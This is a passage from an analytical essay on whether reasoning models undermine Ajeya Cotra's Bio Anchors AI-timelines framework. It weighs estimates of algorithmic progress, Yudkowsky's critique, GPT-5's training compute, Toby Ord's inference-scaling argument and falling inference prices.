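| Algorithms improve 3× a year, with no limit | 2032 |
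| The same, and physical compute grows 3.6× a year from 2025 | 2030 |

The second row shows that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress leaves the date unchanged, because Cotra also capped total algorithmic improvement at a thousandfold. At 3× a year, algorithms reach that limit in 2026 instead of 2040, but the necessary hardware and money still aren't available until 2043. Among the other neural-network anchors, the short-horizon date moves by about a year and the long-horizon date doesn't move.

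Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current estimates. This is true only if the correction also removes the limit. Reaching the 2030 date requires algorithms about 80,000 times more efficient than in 2020 and a training run costing around $200 billion at the hardware prices Cotra expected, a cost within her spending ceiling.

Even so, the calculation supports his main point. It reaches 2030 with a brain-sized model, a horizon of hours and no allowance for AI speeding up research. Someone who knew the measured trends and didn't assume they would run out could have got this date from Cotra's framework without knowing about reasoning models. The limits on these trends were guesses, and the hundredfold limit for the short-horizon anchor was probably passed in about 2024 if the 3× figure is right. That figure is uncertain, though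 *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other estimates between 3× and 4×.

### Was the change in 2024 too small to matter?

Alexander sees faster growth from around 2024 in the length of the tasks that AIs could complete, and he connects it with reasoning models. He doubts that this change explains much of Cotra's error. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that it affected a quantity she wasn't measuring and was probably too small to show up in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

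His point about measurement is hard to combine with the argument from definition. If reasoning training lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute, the gain counts as algorithmic progress, which Cotra did estimate. Task length is one way of observing capability, so she forecast one cause of its growth even though she didn't forecast task length itself. A defender who wants to count reasoning gains as algorithmic progress should therefore drop this point and rely on size.

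The claim about size is more plausible, and correcting the rate of algorithmic progress strengthens it. Suppose for illustration that reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. At Cotra's pace for the medium-horizon anchor, that is almost seven years of algorithmic progress arriving at once. At the measured rate of 3× a year, it is about two years' worth. A gain that would have shocked someone who accepted the slower rate would have seemed large but manageable to someone using the measured one.

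In a report on its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) says that leading benchmarks show capabilities accelerating, and attributes this to the arrival of reasoning models. This is consistent with Alexander's view, because an advance can dominate two years of benchmark results and still account for only a small part of the progress needed to get from GPT-3 to a transformative model. But "too small" is a judgment relative to the length of Cotra's forecast, and it would be a bad guide to forecasting the next three years.

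The best evidence that reasoning models didn't cause Cotra's error is that pretraining data from before o1 already showed faster algorithmic progress than she assumed. The retrospective shows that her forecast would have been too late even without reasoning models, but not whether their gains continued the earlier trend or added to it. Crox didn't try to settle this. He left the new techniques out of his main estimates and noted that they might have raised algorithmic progress from about 3× a year to 10× or more, in which case his most aggressive scenario would be the best guide. If reasoning models turned out to matter that much, the framework would account for them by using a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

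### Corrections made with hindsight

It is easy to repair a forecast with hindsight, and the rerun's 2030 date can't yet be checked against the outcome. Alexander instead tests the date against what well-informed people now expect, and the two match. Those people have seen the same trends and models as Crox, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The inputs are better supported, because Epoch AI measured growth in compute and efficiency without needing to hit any particular date.

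Some readers of the retrospective also suspected that if Cotra had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander answered that she had little freedom over the rate because she had only one relevant study. That is reasonable for the rate, but her own revision suggests that the rest of the model left plenty of room for adjustment. In August 2022, as Hadshar records, she moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, and less to events in the world. None of the reasons she listed was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed.

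Defenders of the framework disagree about what went wrong. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one of them blames the late date mainly on a missing feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research before it becomes transformative. Davidson's extension added that loop, and someone who worked on it says the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Alexander thinks the missing loop can't explain the error so far, because in early 2026 he believed the effect had barely begun. Either diagnosis, a faster trend or a missing feedback loop, would save the framework, but the feedback loop implies that progress will accelerate in the coming years rather than continue at a steady rate.

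Forecasters who got early dates from Cotra's spreadsheet before reasoning models existed seem to offer the best evidence for this case. Alexander praises Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for expecting faster algorithmic progress. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn reran the model and got a median of about 2036, or 2032 with more aggressive settings. By December 2023, nine months before o1, he thought 2030 or earlier was more likely.

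However, Hobbhahn's early dates come more from his changes to the anchors than from his rate of algorithmic progress. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is only about 1.6× a year. By 2036, this rate makes the medium-horizon requirement eight times smaller than Cotra's rate does. He assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. If the number of parameters shrinks in proportion, her formula gives a training requirement about 500 times smaller. Hobbhahn also cut the combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors from 20% to 4%.

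Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, went further. He recalls changing each parameter in the spreadsheet to a value he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Instead of using the anchors, his *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) asks how likely it is that researchers with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute could build transformative AI. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above the middle of Cotra's distribution. Kokotajlo answers by imagining particular systems that people might build with that much compute, so his argument doesn't have to rely on estimates of the brain.

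This matters because the training requirement is the least measurable part of the forecast. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of Davidson's work, describes it as the most subjective factor. Epoch AI can correct a growth rate with data, but no comparable data exist for how much compute a transformative model needs. Kokotajlo kept Cotra's division of the problem into required compute, algorithmic progress and affordable compute, and he has said everyone's forecasts should be variations on it. Reasoning models are compatible with that division, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would be incompatible with it.

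## The case that reasoning gains break the framework

Critics of Bio Anchors consider this flexibility a flaw. They argue that if no discovery could conflict with the framework, it predicts nothing by itself, and its forecasts depend entirely on the numbers people put in. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines almost three years before o1 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with a series of forecasters, the last of which is Open Philanthropy. In 2026 another critic, replying to Alexander's retrospective, wrote that reasoning models were exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had been talking about.

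### Why the brain might be no guide

Yudkowsky writes that the date of AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, depends on three things. The first is how much computing power people have, which is easy to graph. The second is how much they know about building minds, which nobody knows how to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge, which he thinks we know almost nothing about. Biology gives one data point, the computing power evolution needed, but evolution's methods were unlike any engineer's.

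Yudkowsky compares this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy very differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that the comparison sounds more plausible for computation only because we understand it less well. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, describes an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, predicts that spaceships will arrive when ships are as big as the Moon, and, with some fudging, gets a date of 2052.

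In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers that its model already has a term for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replies that developers will do something that uses computing power differently, not a more efficient version of the training run Cotra imagined. He then applies her assumption that the compute required halves steadily to the past. It implies that researchers could have matched GPT-2 using pre-transformer methods and about twice the compute, and that the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky finds this absurd. Deep networks barely worked in 2006, and there was no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models.

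The implication is less absurd at the measured rate of 3× a year, but the problem remains. Ten years at that rate is equivalent to giving the Go programs of 2006 about 60,000 times as much compute. Even an increase that large isn't enough if a method stops improving beyond some scale, and neither is any larger one.

Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, gave the best reply in the comments. He thinks each algorithm works well over a limited range of compute, and that new algorithms help mainly by extending that range. If so, capability can keep rising with compute as long as researchers find each new algorithm in time. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, found it suspicious that one smooth relationship should hold across very different algorithms.

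Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with her report, contributed figures from chess. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware seems to matter more. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software seems far more important, because the old programs can't reach that standard by scaling up.

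Cotra's forecast needs the second kind of comparison, since it estimates how much compute 2020 methods would need to build something that doesn't exist yet. Her evidence on algorithms was of the first kind, measuring how much less compute later methods needed to match AlexNet. If AI is like chess, the first number could be modest while the second is enormous or infinite. Cotra's safeguard against this was her 90% confidence that 2020 methods would work at some scale, which is what Yudkowsky really disputes.

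A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defends the brain estimate, calling this family of forecasts a bad way to predict timelines but better than all the others. He argues that people have compared natural and human-made artefacts in a few cases where the answer is known, and the approach seems to more or less work. He admits that the published support is small and fragile. He would trust it more if researchers compared more artefacts and found that the gap between nature and engineering was similar across fields in, say, 1950 and 2000. His argument makes the brain a weak anchor, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it is no anchor at all.

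His main historical example is also weaker than it looks. He says the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, based on the computing power of the brain. Computers reached that power in 2008 without producing strong AI. But commenters who went back to Moravec's 1988 book read it as predicting strong AI for about 2028, or for sometime between 2010 and 2030. On either reading, it's too early to call the forecast a failure.

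### Earlier either way

Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's date was too late, whichever method succeeded. Either existing methods could produce AGI soon, in which case it would arrive well before 2050, or researchers had thirty years and a strong incentive to find a method that needed less compute.

This leaves out the possibility that existing methods fail and their replacement takes longer to find, or costs more. Alexander pointed out in 2022 that earlier forecasters had erred in that direction. Moravec, for instance, could not have known that AI would need an enormous training phase. Yudkowsky raises this objection in his own dialogue and grants that it has some merit. He concludes that Cotra's estimate provides very little information about the date in either direction and, separately, that her date is too late according to his own model of AI. To support the second claim, he notes that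 methods had been moving away from blind search, which is how evolution works, and towards the efficiency of a single brain.

How well did this do? The direction looks right. Astral Codex Ten credits Yudkowsky's reasoning and says it was the first possibility, deep learning paying off quickly, that came true. But he gave no median year, only an admission that he seemed to be acting as if it fell well before 2050. He didn't foresee reasoning models either. The technique he used as an illustration was mixture of experts, which trains smaller networks in pieces and combines them, and he said he didn't really expect it to go anywhere. (It did. DeepSeek's R1 uses it.)

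He also suspected that the GPT design, scaled to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has trained a model that large, but there was little sign of a plateau by early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend across Meta's Llama 3 models would suggest.

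Reasoning models can't show whether the either-way argument is right, because they are consistent with both of its branches. They could be deep learning succeeding quickly, or the method that needs less compute and that researchers were bound to find. Only the late arrival of transformative AI would count against the argument.

Elsewhere, though, Yudkowsky sets a definite threshold, writing that even a fairly small shift within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half over two years. Reasoning training meets this threshold if it was worth anything close to a tenfold increase in compute. But the ordinary trend of 3× a year had already met it, since that amounts to 9× over two years. By this standard, Cotra's numbers failed before o1, as her defenders already accept.

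Alexander had a much bigger change in mind when he wrote that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by 2026. He compares it to the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 and people could build in 1920. This reading also has support, because Yudkowsky suggests that the first AGI might have a major component that isn't a neural network. Reasoning models are neural networks that developers train by adjusting parameters in the usual way, so Alexander is right if that is the standard.

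### GPT-5 and the missing compute

The 2026 critic concedes that reasoning models don't feel like as big a change as the transformer, but argues that progress sped up even though training compute grew more slowly than between earlier generations. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If the critic is right, the relationship between compute and capability that Cotra relied on had changed.

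The compute figures hold up fairly well.

| Step | Change in training compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 100× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 10× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 2.5× |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | a decrease |

*Notes and updates on GPT 5* gives the first two figures. The tenfold step also matches OpenAI's goal. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, described GPT-4.5 as "aiming for another 10x jump" in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*. The 2.5× comes from the critic's footnote, which reproduces an answer from the chatbot Claude. That answer lists GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 at 5 × 10²⁵, and attributes the GPT-5 figure to Epoch AI.

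That source is shaky, but it fits with Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and says that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much as GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the old trend.

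Two details make this less damaging to Cotra. She was forecasting how large a training run somebody could afford, and she did well on that. According to Epoch AI, the largest runs were still growing about fivefold a year, although the largest models were no longer the best ones. The figures also cover only each model's final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

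In Cotra's framework, growth in effective compute slowed from about 16× a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to a little over 4× a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 came out nearly three years after GPT-3. Over that period, algorithms improving at 3× a year multiply the hundredfold increase in compute by about 20, so effective compute grew about 2,000-fold. GPT-5 followed about two and a half years later. Better algorithms multiply the 2.5× increase in compute by about 14, so effective compute grew about 35-fold.

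Progress should therefore have slowed a lot. Epoch AI's benchmark data show it speeding up instead, so the critic is right that something else must have made up the difference. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Adding that tenfold gain brings growth in effective compute back to 11–12× a year. This is slightly below the earlier pace, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to mean much.

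The framework can account for GPT-5, but only by adding a large gain that nobody had included beforehand. *Notes and updates on GPT 5*, by a non-technical writer, says GPT-5 was not the jump its writer had expected, one like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If so, there is less to explain.

Critics make three logically independent claims: that capability now depends on more than training compute, that reasoning training has its own scaling curve, and that a term for algorithmic progress doesn't forecast anything if forecasters can adjust it afterwards to fit any result.

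### Capability depends on more than training compute

o1 did better with longer thinking as well as with more training. Cotra's formula sets how much computation a model performs per subjective second, but not how many seconds it may spend on a problem. A model might fail a task after thinking for a minute but succeed after an hour, so the training compute a task requires depends on how long the model is allowed to think.

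Forecasters can repair the framework by specifying how much inference compute the model may use and then asking how much training compute it needs. This makes the forecast more complicated, but it remains meaningful.

A commenter replying to the critic defends Cotra differently, arguing that she was wrong in a way that doesn't undermine her approach. He agrees that having models think for longer was a big deal and says it gave the field two years of progress nearly for free. But he thinks it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people to do the work, so outside narrow domains it can't keep changing how progress scales.

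His two years is about how long a tenfold gain would take at 3× a year. The comparison with wages is less convincing as a permanent limit, because the price of computation keeps falling and wages don't. A task that costs too much this year may be cheap in three years. He also mostly discusses inference, but reasoning models involved a new way of training too.

### A scaling curve of its own

Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything that came after it. Then they found a way to get at least as much benefit from tripling the later compute as from tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, increasing total compute by 2% in this way had about the same effect as nearly tripling it through pretraining.

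Cotra's formula doesn't account for this. It describes one training process, and she took the relationship between model size and data from published scaling studies. Anyone using it would have predicted almost no effect from that extra 2%. So this claim is also true, at least for 2024 and 2025.

But this advantage shrinks as developers scale up reasoning training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale it up tenfold every four months. In September 2025 it expected this growth to last not much more than another year, because tripling reasoning training would soon mean tripling almost the whole training budget. It expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5 for the same reason. Once reasoning training takes up most of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, which Cotra did try to forecast.

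The commenter who defends her also expects the gains to shrink. He says that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining, and that it produced large gains partly because it started from almost nothing. If he is right, the second curve gave AI a one-time gain and will matter less from now on. But if large amounts of reinforcement learning keep working better than pretraining, the old scaling studies will continue to be wrong.

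Alexander returned to the subject in May 2026 with *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a response to people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that when an old method stopped turning scale into results, new methods let progress continue. He thinks the next method would probably start where language models stop working and continue progress at the same rate. He also thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing anything else as long as scaling works.

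The switch to reasoning models doesn't fit this well, even though Alexander includes it in his list of landmark discoveries. GPT-4.5 was on trend, so pretraining still worked, but it wasn't the best value for money. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been a disaster for OpenAI. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* likewise says that researchers had found much cheaper ways to improve performance. Yudkowsky similarly argues that developers buy whatever is cheapest and arrives earliest. A new method can therefore arrive while the old one still works and add to the rate of progress, a possibility Alexander's "same rate" leaves out.

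He partly answers the complaint that nobody can forecast changes of method. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years can be expected to last about nine more. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects an equally big advance in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. This crude forecast doesn't require knowing what the advance will be, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much the advance will reduce the compute needed for AGI, and Cotra's model would need that number.

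### Can the term for algorithmic progress be wrong?

When Open Philanthropy mentions its algorithmic-progress term in the dialogue, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model produce a forecast of thirty years. He is referring to Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, as the 2020 report did with its median of 2050.

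The law is only roughly true. Alexander's 2022 review describes an analysis by the forecaster Matthew Barnett, who found that the trend in past predictions fit it badly. The fit became tolerable once he excluded predictions for dates after 2100, and the median remaining prediction was 25 years away. The law is therefore not much evidence that Cotra tuned her numbers.

Yudkowsky's more serious worry is about hindsight. He expects that if people are still around in 2040, somebody will look back and show that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but nobody can say in advance which trend they will pick. A theory with enough adjustable parts can always be made to fit, and he doesn't see how anyone could have used this theory in the past without already knowing the answer.

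The objection that the algorithmic progress term can't be tested fails against Cotra's original report. She fixed her halving times in advance, and later measurements showed that they were much too long.

The charge is much stronger against some later defenses of her framework. Alexander's corrected inputs replace her rate with 3× a year and keep the rest, which is a reasonable correction of a bad measurement. But suppose reasoning models push the rate up to 10×, and the next discovery pushes it up to 30×. If defenders accept each new number and say that the framework still holds, the algorithmic progress term only records what has already happened. They would have many numbers to choose from, because the estimates mentioned so far run from about 3× to 60× a year, depending on what one counts.

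Defenders can avoid this by sticking to a rate. The 3× figure predates reasoning models, so it can be tested against what came next. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability with the same inference compute should be about 27 times lower at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2023. If it is actually hundreds of times lower, the rate was wrong again, even if the extra gain is called algorithmic progress.

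Yudkowsky offers no rate. He advises people to plan on getting no more than two years of warning, and says that anyone with a solid enough model to produce a date like 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about the near future. Cotra did make such predictions about the size of training runs and the pace of algorithmic progress. In his essay, Yudkowsky comes closest to making one when he guesses that GPT models will level off soon after GPT-3.

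## The case that much of the gain is bought with inference compute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks that much of the apparent improvement in reasoning models comes from using more compute on each answer. If he is right, reasoning training moved much of the cost from training, which a developer pays for once, to each use of the model. It would then be neither a much cheaper way to produce a capable model nor a powerful new way to scale up training.

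*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning improves a language model's answers at a fixed length, which takes no extra compute after training. It also teaches the model to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, which take more compute on every question. Ord estimates that the first round of reasoning training added about 1% to the cost of training a model. Reaching the headline scores could take 30 times as much inference compute. The leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

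### Separating the two effects

To measure each effect, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) compares a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was its base model. Epoch AI had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with several limits on how long it could think. Ord plotted its scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line.

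He then used the line to estimate what the reasoning model would score if its answers were as short as the base model's. The gain at equal length is that estimate minus the base model's actual score. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
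| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad qualifier practice) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The usual reply is that reasoning models beat their base models even with thinking turned off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, outscores its predecessor on maths and science without extended thinking. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) uses this comparison to separate the effects of training and longer thinking, and attributes about half the gain to each.

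But even with thinking turned off, the newer model writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one, according to Epoch AI's data. On the AIME problems, the score rises by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the length adds about 9 points. That is more than twice the gain Ord attributes to better answers at equal length. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the gain comes without extra tokens.

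Ord's own split may instead understate the effect of training. He measures that effect at the base model's short answer length, where it could be smallest, and he has no data on how the base model would perform with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens alone would have helped little, the 45 points on AIME needed both the training and the tokens, and there is no natural way to divide the credit. His percentages are best read as the share of the gain that users must pay for with every query, since reinforcement learning may have caused much more of the gain than he attributes to it.

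### Thirty times the tokens or ten times the training

Epoch AI equates the whole gain with the effect of using roughly ten times as much training compute. Ord objects to treating reinforcement learning as a way to train a smarter model with little compute, because that leaves out the extra compute used for every answer. A model actually trained with ten times the compute would get the higher scores without longer answers.

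By a rough calculation from Ord's figures, longer answers could explain all of the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimates. Ord cites two estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves capability about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. At that rate, 30 times the inference compute is worth about ten times the training compute. The close match is partly luck, since one of the two estimates comes from programs that play board games.

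Whether long reasoning or a larger training run uses less compute depends on how people use the model. Suppose a developer uses one unit of compute to train a model and one unit to run it. If every answer becomes 30 times as long, the total rises from 2 units to 31. A model trained with ten times the compute would typically have about three times the parameters, so training and running it would take about 13 units. In this example, long reasoning uses less compute only if fewer than about two in five questions need it.

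### The returns to more reinforcement learning

More reinforcement learning might shift the balance back towards training, but Ord expects the returns to be poor. He compares the two charts OpenAI released with o1, each covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. That increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more inference.

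Later models fit this pattern. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar amount. These comparisons also count against the simplest version of Ord's view, because they show that more training can reduce the number of tokens needed per answer.

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute overall while it was a small part of the training budget. In July 2025, xAI released a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4. Ord calculates that at that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he predicted a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027.

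Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure relies on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts. Better algorithms and training tasks could also change the slope. In one set of much smaller-scale experiments, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. If the slope Ord measured were doubled, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by a given factor would improve performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor. His figure describes how OpenAI trained its first reasoning models, when it had little reason to economise, and may not hold for later ones.

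### Why falling prices weaken the argument

The extra inference cost of each answer matters less if it soon disappears. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the price per token, so their figures include the cost of long reasoning. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

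Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and part from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition keeps their prices near cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about 3× a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This rate happens to match Epoch AI's rate for training, but it measures the computation needed to run a model. The 3× rate also applies only to the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, they found no clear improvement on GPQA Diamond after allowing for hardware.

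If the price of a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a thirtyfold increase in cost is offset in about a year and a half to two years. Ord's argument would then apply mostly to what a capability costs when it first appears.

One reason for the fall is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI found that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

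Distillation can even pass reasoning skill to models that aren't reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from an early version of R1. The inference compute spent on R1's reasoning thus produced training data for V3. This may have limits, since heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

### Why spending at the frontier supports it

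While old capabilities were getting cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They cite o3, which cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) acknowledges the expense but says that brute-force computation alone didn't produce the result.

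The price study also estimates how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost. On GPQA Diamond, controlling for price cuts the rate of progress among the best-value models by about half, which is good evidence for Ord's argument. On AIME, it cuts the rate by only about 15%.

That second result can be reconciled with Ord's estimate that longer reasoning accounts for 92% of the gain on AIME, because the two cover different periods. Ord compared two models released a few months apart, whereas the price study covers 20 months, long enough for cheap models to catch up. In its data, a model that cost ten cents to run through the AIME problems did about as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier. Longer reasoning can therefore explain nearly all of the jump when a reasoning model first appears but only a little of the progress over the next two years.

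### Longer answers or bigger tasks?

Models also use more tokens because people give them larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that performance gains should be attributed to inference scaling only when spending on inference rises relative to the cost of human labour for the same task. If a model can take on a task twice as long for twice the money, it has become more capable, but its cost relative to human labour has not risen.

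In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used METR's data on software tasks to estimate the cost of running a model per hour of work a human would need to do the same task. On tasks near the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost about $350 per hour, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord cautioned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's, so the true costs were probably lower.

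Anders Cairns Woodruff, in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* (2026), drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. He found that frontier models completed tasks of this length for about 3% of the human cost, and that this percentage hadn't risen as models improved. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length, which still doubled about every three months.

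Woodruff thinks Ord's method inflates the hourly cost because it divides a budget large enough for the hardest tasks by the length of a more typical task. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method assigns them a budget of more than $10. Woodruff's main figures leave out failed attempts. Including them noticeably raises the costs of o1 and o3 but makes little difference for most other models.

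Woodruff's case is stronger than Ord's because he uses the costs of individual tasks and covers more models. Ord's argument works best for exam questions, where the task stays the same while the model thinks for longer. It explains much less of the later growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete.

### What the other readings would have to concede

If Ord is right, people who count reasoning gains as algorithmic progress must measure those gains at a fixed inference budget. Assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, his percentages imply that the tenfold figure falls to between 1.2× and 2.4× at equal answer length. At the usual rate of 3× a year, that is two to ten months of algorithmic progress.

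The tenfold gain also helped reconcile GPT-5 with Cotra's framework. With the smaller figure, effective compute grew only about 4.5× to 6× a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with 16× between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Defenders of the framework would then have to attribute much of GPT-5's remaining improvement to using more compute on each answer, which Cotra's formula doesn't include.

They would also have to accept that being able to train a transformative model doesn't mean being able to afford to use it widely. If the first such model were 30 times too expensive to run, recent price trends imply that wide use would be delayed by about two years. That delay is small compared with the range of Cotra's forecast but large for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030.

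Critics of the framework could still claim that capability depends on more than training compute, since Ord's argument relies on that claim. But they would have to concede that the new scaling curve for training is weak and that much of the apparent break is an old trade-off between training and inference compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2023 model in which inference compute substitutes for training compute, and concludes that scaling either has diminishing returns. On that view, setting an inference budget would be enough to repair Cotra's forecast.

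Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute, so Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks.

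## How to tell a paradigm break from algorithmic progress

Whether tasks like these show a paradigm break depends on the definition of "paradigm", which varies. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls reasoning training a new paradigm because it added a new type of scaling. Alexander had something more like the invention of the airplane in mind. The most useful definition for forecasters is an advance that changes what they must measure, not just the value of something they already measure. Several other criteria are in use, and they give different answers about reasoning models.

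### Years of progress at once

The simplest criterion is the size of the jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years earlier it arrived than the previous trend predicted. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new development takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large.

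By this test, reasoning models are not a break. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. Even a hundredfold gain, the top of Epoch AI's range for early reasoning models, equals only about four. The transformer is not a break either, since its estimated 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels also equals about four years of progress.

These verdicts depend heavily on the assumed trend. At the pace Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon anchor, a hundredfold gain equals 13 years of progress and passes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a similar example, in which the tonnage of British warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola. The choice of metric also matters. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the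 trend in energy per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly an advance in energy per dollar.

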